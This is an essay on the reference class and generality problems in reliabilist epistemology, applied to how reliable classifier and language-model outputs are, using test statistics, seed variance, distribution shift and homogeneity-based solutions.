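# The reference class problem for the reliability of learned systems' outputs

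## What reliability is, and why a single case has many probabilities

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "hammer", and someone who cannot see the photograph trusts the label. The natural way to find out how likely the label is to be right is to work out what share of the classifier's other labels were correct. But that share may differ depending on whether we count every photograph the classifier has ever labelled, only photographs of tools, or only photographs taken in bad light. The set of cases we count is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. The problem is much older than computers. It matters here because many philosophers think a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable source, and reliability seems to be exactly this sort of share.

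The classifier is a learned system, which means that its developers fitted it to examples instead of writing rules for recognising hammers. They collected many labelled photographs (the training data), and a fitting procedure adjusted the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its labels mostly agreed with the given ones. A program can do well on the photographs it was fitted to and badly on new ones, so developers keep some labelled photographs out of the fitting and test the program on these held-out data afterwards. The share it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

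Held-out accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on new photographs if they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A distribution specifies which cases turn up and how often. Product pictures from an online shop have a different distribution from snapshots of a building site, even if both include hammers. If f(x) is the label that the program gives to an input x, and y is the true label, then the program's accuracy under a distribution D is the probability that f(x) = y when the pair (x, y) comes from D. This accuracy can change when D changes, even if the program stays the same. An out-of-distribution input is one from a different source or mix of cases than the training data. D is in effect a weighted reference class, and we can't tell from a single photograph alone which D it came from.

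### Process reliabilism and the generality problem

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a type of process that yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, reached this view by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually produce true ones. Goldman proposed that this difference in reliability accounts for the difference in justification. His proposal also fits the way people grade beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far off, and beliefs from distant glimpses tend to be wrong more often. Goldman gave no exact figure for how reliable a process must be, but he thought it clear that an imperfect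 process can still justify beliefs, so some justified beliefs are false.

The theory suits beliefs taken from learned systems in two ways. First, it states its conditions in terms such as truth, cause and frequency, and avoids terms such as "evidence" or "good reason", which are already evaluative. The prospect of doing this has been a major motive for reliabilism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). Second, the believer need not know that the process is reliable, or be able to say what justifies the belief. The person who trusts the label "hammer" could be justified without having seen any test results.

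Reliability then depends on what counts as "the process". The person reads the label and forms a belief only once, and a single act has no success rate. Goldman points out that only types, the repeatable kinds that acts fall under, have statistical properties such as producing truth 80% of the time. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, draws a comparison with clocks and medicines, whose reliability also depends on how they perform over many uses. So before anyone can say whether a belief was reliably formed, someone has to choose a type for the act from the many it falls under.

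*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) illustrates this with an ordinary example. Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple nearby and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is surely justified. But the process that produced it belongs to several types at once, and they differ in reliability. Forming a belief by sight is fairly reliable. Judging that a maple is near from a characteristically maple-like visual experience is much more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, although in this case the obstruction was a pane of glass. Reliabilism does not settle whether Smith's belief is justified until it specifies which type counts, and the problem of specifying it is the generality problem.

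Alston quotes Richard Feldman's names for the problems with process types that are too narrow or too broad. In the Single Case Problem, the type is so narrow that it has only one instance. Its success rate is then 100% or 0%, so every true belief comes out justified and every false one unjustified. The No-Distinction Problem arises when a type is very broad, such as "inferring", so that careful and careless inferences all get the same grade. Alston thinks he can solve the Single Case Problem by treating reliability as how well a process would do over a suitable run of cases, including cases that never happen. This works for a human glance, which can go differently on another occasion, but it helps less with a classifier that always gives the same file the same label. For the type "running this program on this file", the success rate over all possible runs is still 100% or 0%.

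Conee and Feldman argue that one cannot simply pick the sensible type each time. They compare this to a theory on which "the suitable type" of horse wins races. If the theorist names the suitable features only after seeing which horse won, the theory explains nothing. They ask that a solution be principled, classify beliefs defensibly, and keep to the spirit of reliabilism. The last demand rules out recognising just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", since evidence rather than reliability would then determine which beliefs are justified. They consider the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Alston, writing earlier, was more hopeful and held that facts about the believer's psychology single out one type.

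### The reference class problem

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn met the same difficulty in probability theory more than a hundred years earlier. He asked how to find the chance that a given man, John Smith, will survive the coming year. Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed, for illustration, that 98 in 100 thirty-year-old men live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, so examining him more closely will not show which statistic to use.

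Venn thought the difficulty was mild when the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within mankind and mankind within the animals. A narrower class resembles the individual more closely, so one should prefer it unless it contains too few cases to give a stable figure. People usually make this trade-off without noticing.

The problem is much worse when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it. These figures do not settle what a doctor should tell a consumptive Englishman. If consumptive English people are a small enough part of both groups, both figures could be true whether all of them got better in Madeira or all got worse. A doctor would probably go by the consumption and ignore the nationality, but as Venn saw, that choice relies on medical knowledge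 that the statistics do not contain.

Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed the best-known rule for dealing with it. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces a passage in which he considers a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis and asks whether to use the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. He found the answer obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." Under this rule, we would use the figures for forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, if good ones exist. The rule is sound when one class contains the other, but when classes partly overlap, it helps only if someone has counted the cases that belong to both.

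Often nobody has, and a case much discussed in connection with legal evidence shows what happens then. A thousand people attended a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid. Ten of the attendees were former Boy Scouts, and 9 of these paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of these paid. Alfred, who attended, is both a Canadian and a former Scout. What is the probability that he did not pay?

| Reference class | Attended | Paid | Probability that Alfred did not pay |
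|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 990/1,000 = 0.99 |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

The first class is easy to set aside, since the other two lie inside it. Neither of those lies inside the other, though, and there is no separate count for Canadian former Scouts. (The figures have a small flaw. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so at least one person who is both must have paid. If Alfred is the only one, he paid for certain. With eleven payers in place of ten the flaw goes away, and the first probability is 0.989, which still rounds to 0.99.)

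*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often available in Alfred's position, even without data on the overlap. According to the paper, Reichenbach's followers usually hold that one should draw no inference at all. Abstaining is a problem if the question is about justification, because the person in front of the screen already has a belief about the hammer. Like Alfred, the hammer photograph belongs to several overlapping classes, such as photographs of tools, photographs from this camera and photographs with a cluttered background. Someone may well have test results for each of these classes but none for the combination.

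### The type, the range, and the time and world

The generality problem is nearly the same as the reference class problem for beliefs. But a belief's success rate depends on more than one choice, and these choices are easy to confuse.

Choosing the process type means deciding whether to describe what the person did as believing this classifier, believing image classifiers, or believing what appears on a screen. Even if we choose "believing this classifier", we must still settle the range of evaluation, which is the set of cases within the type that we count. The classifier will accept any grid of pixels, and most possible grids look like static, so almost any classifier would seem hopelessly unreliable if we counted them all. Counting only photographs that people actually take would give a higher reliability, and counting only photographs resembling this one might raise or lower that figure.

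Conee and Feldman treat choosing the range of situations over which to measure reliability as a second task for reliabilists, separate from the generality problem, and they adopt Alston's answer for their purposes. Alston noted that ordinary perception would also do badly over all possible situations, since good enough replicas or holograms could fool anybody. He therefore required only a high proportion of truths over "situations of the sort we typically encounter". Similarly, a thermometer can be reliable even though it would give a wrong reading on the sun. He granted that what counts as typical is vague and can change with technology, and he thought this was the right amount of vagueness. Other reliabilists use a narrower range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in scenarios linked to the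 one at hand.

Type and range are different things, although narrowing either can produce the same number. "Believing this classifier about well-lit photographs" could describe a narrow type, or a broad type with a narrow range. Type and range differ in what each can depend on. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. On that reading, if the believer never sees the photograph, its lighting can affect the range but can't be part of the type, because it makes no difference to anything in the believer's head.

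Reliability also depends on the time and the world in which the cases occur. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that reliabilists have mostly neglected time. Storm forecasting is right more often now than it was before modern instruments, and it may get worse again if the climate becomes more erratic. To judge whether it is reliable, one could count every forecast up to today, only forecasts made around now, or every forecast that anyone will ever make, and these counts can disagree. Similarly, a program that recognises telephones could have an excellent record up to the year when telephones changed shape and a poor one afterwards. Frise accepts that this problem and the generality problem both look like versions of the reference class problem, but he denies that they are the same. This seems right to me, because choosing the type "visual experience in good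 light" leaves open whether visual experiences from last century count, and choosing the period leaves open the type.

The question about worlds comes from Goldman's example of a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking is reliable there, but Goldman was unsure whether the beliefs it produces are justified. He considered accepting that they are, counting only environments that nobody manipulates, or judging processes by their record in the actual world, whichever world the believer lives in. The choice between actual and merely possible cases also matters for the classifier. If nobody has ever shown it a hammer on snow, whether its failure there would count against it depends on whether possible photographs are counted.

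### What the probability is a probability of

The word "probability" has several senses. A frequency is the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. In hypothetical frequentism, which Hájek attacks in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, it is the share that an endless sequence of such cases would approach. A propensity is a disposition to produce a certain outcome, which a thing can have without ever showing it, as a rubber band is elastic even if nobody stretches it. A degree of belief is how confident someone is, or ought to be, that something is true.

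Held-out accuracy is a frequency. Goldman left open whether the reliability that matters for justification is a frequency or a propensity, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague on this point. Alston argued that reliability must be a propensity, since a thermometer fresh off the assembly line can be reliable before anyone has used it. Switching from frequencies to propensities does not obviously help us choose a reference class, however. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of all the main interpretations of probability face the problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that, for judgments about individuals like those made in medicine, calling the probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts should constrain it.

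Another confusion, more common in practice, is between the probability that a predicted thing is so and the probability that the output is correct. In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, of which 20 show hammers. It gets 930 labels right overall. It gives the label "hammer" 25 times, and 18 of those photographs do show hammers. The chance that a photograph from this set shows a hammer is 20/1,000, or 2%. The chance that a label from this set is correct is 930/1,000, or 93%. Neither figure is a useful estimate of the other.

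Now restrict the class to the 25 photographs with the label "hammer". Here the label is correct exactly when the photograph shows a hammer, so the two probabilities have to be equal, and both are 18/25, or 72%. In symbols, for any class S in which "hammer" occurs as an output,

P(f(x) = y | f(x) = hammer, x in S) = P(y = hammer | f(x) = hammer, x in S).

The equation holds for any definite label that is either right or wrong. It does not apply to a program that outputs "70% chance of rain", because a dry day does not show that output to be mistaken. It also does not specify what S should be, and it leaves the reliabilist with two candidate figures for the hammer belief, 93% for the type "believing this classifier" and 72% for the type "believing this classifier when the label is 'hammer'". Someone about to act on that label would presumably want to know the 72% figure.

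## The success frequencies that training and testing supply

The classifier's developers have plenty of records of its successes and failures, but those records yield several kinds of success rate, depending on what the developers count over and what they hold fixed. The records alone therefore don't settle which number the person who trusts the label "hammer" should use.

| Success rate | What the count runs over | What stays fixed |
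|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Examples used in the fitting | The program |
| Success across checkpoints | Copies of the program saved during training | The question and the training run |
| Held-out accuracy | Examples kept out of the fitting | The program |
| Success across retrainings | Programs trained again with different random choices | The question and the training method |
| Success across repeated samples | Answers that one program gives to one prompt | The program and the prompt |
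| Accuracy in use | Inputs that people submit over some period | The program, until someone updates it |

The fitting procedure reduces the average error on the training data, but this doesn't make the training distribution the class that the program is "for". A low average error doesn't show where the errors fall, and the training data can be treated as a sample from more than one distribution. The same photographs are a sample of pictures from certain websites, of pictures taken before a certain year, and of pictures that human labellers could agree about. A new photograph may belong to one of these populations and not to the others.

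### Training data and checkpoints

Training accuracy usually starts near the level of guessing and rises as fitting continues. It can reach 100% if the program has enough parameters. This is weak evidence about new photographs, because a program could reach 100% by storing every training photograph with its label. But 100% is still a success frequency, and it would be the right one to use if someone submitted one of the training photographs.

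Even this figure depends on when the developers measure it. In one experiment in *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, the researchers put certain paraphrase items into the training text 256 times each and tested the models every 2,000 training steps. Accuracy on these items rose while the copies were still appearing in the training text, peaked after the last copy, and then fell as training continued on other text.

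Checkpoints, the copies of a program saved at different points in its training, can differ considerably in which questions they answer correctly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 problems with a method that rewards correct answers, and saved eight checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 39.7% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad questions. For 58.7% of the problems, at least one of the eight checkpoints was right. The model therefore solved 19% of the problems at an earlier checkpoint but failed them at the last. Every checkpoint always chose the most probable next piece of text, so random choice of words does not explain the difference.

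Some of the paper's larger figures may reflect guessing more than lost ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, a version of the model trained on worked solutions answered 25.3% of the questions correctly at the end of training, but 81.4% correctly at one checkpoint or another. Someone who guessed at random eight times on each question would get about 25% right on the last guess and 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, right at least once.

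Users only encounter the finished program, but its earlier checkpoints also matter if the process type is something like "believing whatever this training method produces", because the developers could easily have stopped training a little sooner.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Held-out accuracy is better evidence about new cases, and a theorem specifies how good it is. Suppose the developers finish the program first and then test it on n cases that they draw independently from a distribution D. Let p be the program's true accuracy under D, and let p̂ be the share of test cases it gets right. Hoeffding's bound is

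P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the test score misses the true accuracy by ε or more. Setting the right side to 0.05, for a 95% guarantee, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases this is √(3.689/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A program that scores 94% on such a test has a true accuracy between 92.6% and 95.4%, unless the test cases were among the 5% of draws that the guarantee doesn't cover.

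The bound assumes nothing about how the program works or what D is like, so its margin is wide. A more common calculation starts from the variance of a test score, which is p(1 − p)/m for m test cases, as in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026). For a score of 94% on 10,000 cases, it gives a margin of about 0.5 percentage points.

Both calculations require independent draws, so ten photographs of one hammer do not count as ten cases. They also require the developers to settle on the program before seeing its test results. If the test cases and the new photographs come from different distributions, the bound doesn't apply to the new photographs without further assumptions about how the distributions differ.

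The bound covers the average over new draws from D, not any particular output. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as supporting a guarantee about "aggregate performance on future data" from the same distribution. A program that gets 94% of every kind of photograph right has 94% accuracy. So does a program that gets every daytime photograph right and every night photograph wrong, if 6% of the photographs were taken at night. A larger test would shrink the margin around 94%, but it would not help tell these two programs apart unless the developers also sorted the results by time of day.

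### Other programs the same training could have produced

Training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so developers can change the seed and train again on the same data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it could return many different programs that do about equally well on held-out data.

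Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies scored almost identically, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Yet any two copies disagreed on the labels of 16% of the images on average. The researchers also tested the copies on degraded images. On heavily pixelated ones, the average score fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on degraded ones.

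Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data, which affect every program fitted to them. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any program that fitted those data well would be likely to use the ink. With underspecification, a program can succeed on the training data in several ways, and the seed determines which one it learns. Two programs with the same held-out accuracy can therefore have different success rates on the classes that matter to someone with an unusual photograph.

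Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested how much of the variation reflects real differences in quality by training 60,000 networks with one method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test set, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. When he split the test images into two halves, the networks in the top quarter on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Their good scores were mostly luck with particular images, so a developer who reported the test score of the best of many seeds would overstate that network's accuracy. Jordan did find real differences in accuracy when training was unstable or when the test images came from a different distribution, which fits what D'Amour and colleagues saw on degraded images.

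Success rates on individual images differed considerably from the average. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% labelled one test image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. The first image therefore has at least three success rates: 94.42% as a CIFAR-10 test image, 36.2% over retrainings, and either 0% or 100% for the one network that somebody is using.

The seed matters more for some tasks than for others. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) adapted the language model RoBERTa-large to various tasks, using five seeds for each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, average accuracy was 85% and two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68% and two runs disagreed on 21%. Five seeds is a small sample, but the difference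 between the tasks is large.

How much a success frequency varies across training seeds also depends on the property measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small alterations will not change the label. This share varied by 83 percentage points across ten seeds, while earlier work found that ImageNet accuracy varied by only half a point across 50.

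Jordan's reassuring result does not hold everywhere, either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its language-model training with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error. If each question had flipped between right and wrong independently, the variation could not have exceeded the sampling error. So, unless the estimate is a fluke, some runs probably did better than others across many questions at once.

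### Repeated answers to one prompt

A language model usually picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. This seems to avoid the Single Case Problem, because one prompt can have a success rate of 70% instead of 0% or 100%.

Li and colleagues measured success rates by generating 64 answers to each problem. If r is the chance that a single answer is right, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts therefore has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone told that a model "can solve" a problem needs to know which figure is meant, because a person who reads only one answer has a 20% chance of seeing a correct one.

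The success rate for a prompt can differ from the probability that a particular answer is right, though. Suppose a model asked for the year of a treaty answers "1848", correctly, 70% of the time and "1849" the rest of the time. Before reading the answer, one could reasonably give it a 70% chance of being right. But "1849" is always wrong, so P(right | this prompt) is 0.7, whereas P(right | this prompt and the answer "1849") is 0. Once the reference class includes the answer itself, the success rate is again either 0% or 100%.

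The rate also depends on a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. If the model always takes the most probable continuation, in principle it gives the same answer every time. Computing the rate also requires knowing the right answer. It is easy to check how often the model's answers agree, but a model can repeat the same mistake.

### Accuracy in use, over time

In the spring of 2020, people abruptly changed what they bought, and programs that had learned from earlier purchases began to fail. The World Economic Forum (2020), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that systems for managing inventory and recommending content were no longer working properly. Inventory systems are vulnerable to such changes because they depend on demand forecasts.

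A related case comes with figures. The grocery delivery company Instacart used a learned system to predict whether an item would be on the shelf when a shopper reached the store. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that from mid-March a metric for evaluating this system fell from 93% to 61%. Customers had cleared the shelves of toilet paper and hand sanitiser. Instacart itself also blamed supply disruptions and labour shortages, which made stock levels change too quickly for its models. By June, after retraining and other adjustments, the metric had recovered to about 85%. (The article does not make clear whether the metric is exactly the share of correct predictions, but the fall was large on any reading.)

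The system's reliability in April 2020 depends on the period counted, as with Frise's storm forecasts. For simplicity, suppose a system made equally many predictions each week, and 93% were correct for fifty weeks, then 61% for the next five. What Frise calls Historical Reliability, which counts the whole record, would be 90%, while what he calls Proximate Reliability, which counts only recent outputs, would be 61%. Someone deciding whether to trust the next prediction would do better to use the recent figure.

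Frise argues that every choice of period causes problems. If a process is right at the threshold for reliability, the truth of a single output can determine whether all the beliefs it produces are justified. If its record hovers around the threshold, beliefs could repeatedly gain and lose justification without the believer noticing. Making the threshold vague doesn't help, in his view, because one output could still tip a belief from clearly justified to borderline. These objections are much weaker if justification comes in degrees, since one more error would then lower it only slightly, but that doesn't help with choosing the period.

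Instacart faced a practical version of the same choice. It had been retraining its system on several weeks of data and cut this to at most ten days, accepting less data so that it would be more recent. This is Venn's trade-off between close resemblance and a stable figure. Retraining also changes the program, so the earlier record comes from a different one. Whether that record still counts depends on whether the process type is "believing this program" or "believing Instacart's predictions", so in practice the choice of period is tied to the choice of type.

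### Success given the output and success given the truth

Changes in the mix of cases can matter even if the program treats each kind of case as before. For example, a program might only report whether a photograph shows a hammer. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hammers that it labels "hammer". Its specificity is the share of other things that it labels "not a hammer". Both measure how the program labels things whose true identity is given. Someone who sees the label "hammer" and wants to know whether it is true needs the program's precision, which is the share of "hammer" labels that are right.

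Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and the program classifies 10,000 photographs. The number of correct "hammer" labels depends on the prevalence of hammers, which is the share of the photographs that show one.

| | Half show hammers | 1% show hammers |
|---|---|---|
| Hammers labelled "hammer" | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Other things labelled "hammer" | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
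| "Hammer" labels that are right | 4,750 of 5,000 (95%) | 95 of 590 (16%) |
| All labels that are right | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) |

If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and π is prevalence, then

precision = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

When hammers are rare, even a small error rate among the many other objects produces more wrong "hammer" labels than correct ones. Overall accuracy stays at 95%, so it doesn't show that five out of six "hammer" labels are now wrong.

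Goldman's phrase "mostly true beliefs" doesn't specify which of these figures matters. Palermos (2023) argues in *Dimensional Reliabilism* that it has at least four readings: precision, recall, specificity, and the share of negative labels that are right. He thinks epistemologists have mainly had precision in mind because they ask whether someone knows that a particular claim is true. Other goals need other figures. For example, a collector who wants to be sure that the painting in front of her is a Picasso needs high precision, but if she wants to find every Picasso, she also needs high recall. On this view, precision is the relevant figure for the hammer belief.

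That makes the choice of class harder to avoid, because precision depends on how common hammers are in the class. Sensitivity and specificity are also frequencies over a class rather than fixed properties of the program. A program that misses hammers in the dark will have a lower sensitivity over a collection with many night photographs, even if hammers are no more common there than elsewhere.

### A hammer photographed at night

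A hypothetical example combines these difficulties. A classifier chooses among many labels, and its developers test it on 10,000 photographs drawn independently from one source. They then sort the results by label and time of day. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for a proportion, which are usually narrower than Hoeffding's.

| Reference class | Tested | Right | Success rate | 95% interval |
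|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 10,000 | 9,400 | 94% | 93.5% to 94.5% |
| Labelled "hammer" | 400 | 388 | 97% | 95% to 98% |
| Taken at night | 500 | 405 | 81% | 77% to 84% |
| Taken at night and labelled "hammer" | 4 | 3 | 75% | 19% to 99% |

Now the program labels a new night photograph "hammer". The developers can easily set aside the class of all photographs, because they know that this one was taken at night and labeled "hammer", and both facts are relevant. The class defined by both facts contains only four cases, so its interval is too wide to be very useful. Reichenbach's rule of taking the narrowest class with reliable statistics leaves the classes with success rates of 97% and 81%, but it doesn't settle which to use because they only partly overlap.

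A statistician might try to combine the two figures. Errors are about 3.2 times as common at night as overall (19% against 6%). If darkness raised the error rate of "hammer" labels by the same factor, from 3% to about 9.5%, the new label would have about a 90% chance of being right. But this assumes that darkness affects every label alike. At night, the program might label things "hammer" only when they stand out very clearly, which would make those rare labels unusually reliable. Or it might apply the label to any dark shape with a handle, and would then be wrong more often than estimated.

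The two larger classes hardly help to decide this. If all four night-time "hammer" labels had been right, the success rates would have been 97.25% for "hammer" labels and 81.2% for night photographs. If all four had been wrong, the rates would have been 96.25% and 80.4%. These differences are well within the margins of error, so the rates measured for the larger classes are compatible with almost any success rate in the overlap.

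The developers could collect more data, but they would need about 740 night photographs labelled "hammer" to get Hoeffding's margin down to 5 points. At four per 10,000, that means testing about 1.8 million photographs from the original source. Photographing tools at night themselves would be much less work, but those photographs would come from a different source than the person's photograph. Even with enough data, the person's photograph will have some further feature, such as wet ground or an unfamiliar camera, that splits the class again. If the splitting continues until only this photograph is left, the Single Case Problem returns, and finding the success rate requires looking at the photograph. The test results alone don't justify stopping at any particular point before that.

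## Defining the process more narrowly

The developers lack a rule for when to stop splitting, and the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon proposed one in *Statistical Explanation* (1971). He wanted to explain single events with statistics, so he needed a way to choose the class whose frequency applies to an event. His rule was to split a class whenever the split changes the frequency and stop when no further split does. For example, an estimate of whether John Smith will be alive in ten years should take into account his age, occupation and health, because survival rates vary with them. It should ignore his eye colour and his car's number plate, since splitting by these doesn't change the survival rate and leaves fewer cases to count.

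In Salmon's terms, a feature C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

A class is homogeneous for B if no feature is statistically relevant to B within it. Salmon adds that a feature may split the class only if someone could tell which cases have it without knowing which cases have B. If B is drawing a red ball from an urn, "draws made with the left hand" is an acceptable way to split the draws, but "draws of a red ball" is not. His rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class to which the event belongs.

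### Beebe's rule

In 2004 James Beebe turned Salmon's idea into an answer to the generality problem. Dutant and Olsson (2013) describe and attack his proposal in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*. Beebe first requires that all instances of a process type solve the same information-processing problem, use the same procedure and run on the same cognitive architecture (the same set of basic mental capacities). Too many types meet these conditions. If a way of recognising trees meets them, so does the same way of recognising trees on Wednesdays. Beebe therefore chooses the broadest homogeneous type among those that qualify. That type should specify good light and a short distance, because they make visual beliefs true more often, but not the day of the week, which presumably makes no difference.

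This proposal is attractive because it relies on frequencies and facts about processing, without appealing to "good evidence". It also avoids the No-Distinction Problem, because any feature that separates better beliefs from worse ones splits the type, and it seems to avoid the Single Case Problem, because the splitting stops once no further feature makes a difference. It looks easier to apply to programs than to people, since developers can inspect every step of their classifier, while psychologists have to infer how someone recognises a maple.

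On this view, there is a definite success rate for night photographs labelled "hammer", and the only problem was that four test cases gave a poor estimate of it. If "labelled 'hammer'" and "taken at night" were both homogeneous classes, the success rate where they overlap would have to equal both 97% and 81%. That is impossible, so at least one of the two classes needs splitting further.

### Why the rate collapses to 100% or 0%

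Dutant and Olsson argue that Beebe's rule selects either no type or a useless one. Take a type T that has produced both true and false beliefs, and let T+ be the part of T that produced the true ones. The success rate of T+ is 100%, which differs from the rate for T, so T is not homogeneous. A homogeneous type therefore can't mix true and false beliefs, unless it is infinite and has too few exceptions to affect its rate. Any type the rule selects for a false belief is 0% reliable, and any type it selects for a true belief is 100% reliable, so a lucky guess would be perfectly justified. Beebe's first three conditions don't prevent this, because T+ has the same problem, procedure and architecture as T.

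Ignoring small differences doesn't help. Suppose a feature counts only if it changes the success rate by more than 20 points. If a type is right 80% of the time, the feature that defines T+ doesn't count, because T+ is exactly 20 points better. But the feature that picks out the false beliefs does count, because that part of the type is 80 points worse. Every mixed type has a success rate at least 50 points from 0% or at least 50 points from 100%, so the argument works for every cut-off below 50. It also works if a feature counts only when it moves the rate across some threshold for reliability, because a reliable type with one false belief has a part below the threshold, and an unreliable type with one true belief has a part above it.

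Salmon's restriction blocks the proof, because nobody can tell which beliefs belong to T+ without knowing which ones are true. Dutant and Olsson point out that Beebe left the restriction out.

For many learned systems, however, the same conclusion follows even with the restriction in place. Suppose the classifier always gives the same file the same label, and the file settles what the right label is. Let A be a class of photographs with a success rate of 94%, and let x₀ be any file in it. Picking out a file by its pixels requires no knowledge of whether its label is right, so Salmon's restriction allows this split. But

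P(correct | A and x = x₀) is 1 or 0, while P(correct | A) = 0.94.

So A is not homogeneous, and by the same reasoning, neither is any other class with a rate strictly between 0 and 1. The only homogeneous classes are those in which the label is always right or always wrong. The broadest of these are the set of all correct cases and the set of all errors.

Salmon saw that determinists would allow only these two kinds of homogeneous class. He wasn't a determinist himself, and he mentioned radioactive atoms, which no known feature divides into those that will soon decay and those that won't. That reply doesn't work here, because this classifier gives each file a fixed label.

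*Algorithm and Parameters* (Lyons, 2019) gives an example that shows how little the resulting success rate reflects the quality of a process. Someone who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them gets the right answer only for 2 × 2. The broadest homogeneous class for 2 × 2 contains only that problem and has a success rate of 100%, yet the answer "4" is no better justified than the person's other answers.

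### Inputs that leave the answer open

The result is less trivial when chance plays a part. Let p(x) be the chance that the output is correct when the input is x. p(x) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 if the program chooses its answers partly at random, or if the input doesn't determine the right answer. For example, a system that predicts whether groceries are in stock may have identical records for two items when one is on the shelf and the other has just sold out.

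If we define classes by their inputs, the broadest homogeneous classes are now the sets of inputs that share a value of p(x). For example, every input for which p(x) = 0.8 has an 80% chance of success, so any subset of these inputs has a success rate of 80%. If we add an input with a different chance, the class is no longer homogeneous, because that input's chance differs from the new average. With these classes, Beebe's rule would give a definite reliability other than 0 or 1, as he intended.

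Ordinary test results can't reveal this figure, though. Suppose developers test a program on 10,000 different inputs, and it is right on 8,000 of them. Perhaps p(x) is 0.8 for every input. Or perhaps it is 1 for four-fifths of the inputs and 0 for the rest, with the failures scattered in no recognisable pattern. Both hypotheses predict the same results, and testing more inputs once each would not help to decide between them. To estimate p(x), the developers must either observe the same input many times or assume that inputs which are alike in some respect have similar chances of success. Choosing the respect is the reference class problem again. (Multicalibration, a relative of homogeneity designed for finite data, requires agreement with outcomes only on a chosen collection of classes.)

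A language model can be run many times on the same question, and if its output is random, the rate of correct answers can fall between 0 and 1. But once someone has read an answer, they can narrow the class to the runs that gave it. If the question has one right answer, such as the year of the treaty, those runs are all right or all wrong, so the rate is 0 or 1. The rate can stay between 0 and 1 only when the right answer is itself uncertain, as with the groceries.

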